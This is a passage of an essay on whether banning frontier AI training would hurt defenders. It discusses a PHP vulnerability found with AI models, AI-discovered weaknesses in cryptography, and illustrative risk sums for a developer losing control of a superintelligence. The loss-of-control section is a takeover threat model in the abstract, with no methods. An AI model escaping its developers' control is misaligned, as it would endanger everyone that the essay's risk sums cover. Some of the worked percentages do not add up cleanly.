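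A group of companies and volunteers worked on fixes and other protections for about two months, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. They planned to announce the flaws and release the fixes together, but the details leaked first, as Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*. Many site owners shut down their sites to avoid an attack, and Wikipedia shut down some of its services. PHP's maintainers released the fixes on 21 October. Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days earlier, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

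Because of the head start, the maintainers were almost ready when the secret got out, and site owners had to wait hours or days for a fix instead of weeks. In late October SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported some successful attacks but no widespread ones. If criminals had found the flaws first, they could have robbed many websites before anybody knew why.

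It is less clear that the head start prevented a disaster. Wiz said showing how to exploit the flaws took "an exceptionally complex chain of steps", which would have stopped many criminals anyway. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. The October fixes did not end the danger, because another flaw reopened the same line of attack in November, according to Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*.

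The case is also poor evidence that defenders need ever more capable AI. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif said it had used only generally available models, and that its knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the model. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) gives a somewhat different impression, describing OpenAI's programme as a way for volunteers to use security models that the company otherwise restricts. If Calif is right, a ban that August on training new models would not have prevented the audit, and a criminal could have rented the same model.

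Finding the flaws may not have been the main problem. Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small team of maintainers had known about the bug for two years. Volunteers maintain much of the internet's basic software, and they may need money and staff at least as much as better ways to find flaws. A government could pay for both under a ban.

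### The weaknesses in cryptography

The strongest recent case for continuing research comes from a joint statement of 5 December 2026. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies told the American government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods.

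They say there is no immediate threat to the public, and a replacement is ready. NIST, the American standards agency, has published newer standards that rely on different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move all their own systems to these standards by mid-2027, instead of taking several more years.

Here more capable AI gave defenders a warning they might not otherwise have had. A ban on training stronger models, imposed a year or two earlier, would probably have delayed that warning. If a government hostile to the United States had found the weaknesses first, it could have kept them secret and used them for years.

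The companies go further and argue, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Their own discovery does little to show that adversaries would make such progress without them, because they are two of the world's leading AI companies and found the weaknesses with models that outsiders do not have. Adversaries might well have found the same weaknesses later, but how much later depends on how quickly they can develop such models without the leading companies' work to follow. Both companies would also lose a great deal of business if governments stopped frontier research.

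The lead may be too short for most of the people who need it. The AI Security Institute estimates that open models have been four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. If the same lag applied to this kind of mathematics and began on the day of the announcement, then sometime between early April and early July 2027 anyone might be able to download a model that can find the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI would have nearly finished moving their systems by then, but many hospitals, banks and small firms would hardly have started. The lag could be longer, because the models that made the discovery were still unreleased and the companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with such attacks.

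The announcement may also have shortened the lead, since rivals now know there is something to find. Changing the cryptography cannot protect messages that a spy has already recorded. If the weaknesses affect encryption, the spy could still read those messages later.

In both cases, how much a ban would hurt defenders depends on who is outside it. A gang that relies on other people's models would have no newer models than its victims, who could use the time to fix their software. China could keep training better models, leaving its targets to defend themselves with older ones, which is what Reynolds feared. The jump from 10 to 40 per cent is therefore much more plausible for a great power than for a gang.

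### When nobody can control the technology

The argument that an imperfect ban is worse than none assumes that the danger is misuse. If a thief uses an AI model to steal, it helps the victim to have a better one. But if a developer loses control of a superintelligence, the system itself is the danger, and the developer's good intentions don't protect anyone. If a well-meaning company builds such a system before its rivals and loses control of it, the catastrophe just happens sooner.

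The sum then gives a very different answer. Suppose, again only for illustration, that anyone who builds a superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance of losing control of it and causing a catastrophe. Without a ban, the restricting states are certain to build one, and outsiders have a 50 per cent chance of doing so. The total is 50% + (50% × 50%) = 75%, or 62.5 per cent after subtracting the overlap, where both cause a catastrophe. With a ban that does not slow outsiders at all, the total is 1% + (50% × 50%) = 26%.

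The states that ban the technology lose no defence in this case, so the ban helps even if outsiders remain as reckless as before. Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, this one does not require outsiders to agree that the technology would kill them too.

The best reply is that a careful developer might keep control of its superintelligence and could then use it to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Suppose this would completely remove the danger from outsiders. The risk without a ban is then the chance that the careful developer loses control. Using the same illustrative numbers, if a ban does not slow outsiders, going ahead is safer when that chance is below 26 per cent. If the ban reduces the outsiders' chance of success to 20 per cent, the total risk with the ban is 1% + (20% × 50%) = 11%, so going ahead is safer only when the careful developer's chance of losing control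 is below 11 per cent.

A lead therefore helps only if the developer can use it to learn how to control the system. If two years of safety work would cut the chance of failure from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, going ahead would be slightly safer than even the ban that slows outsiders. If the work would cut it only to 40 per cent, the restricting states would be safer stopping, even if nobody else stopped.
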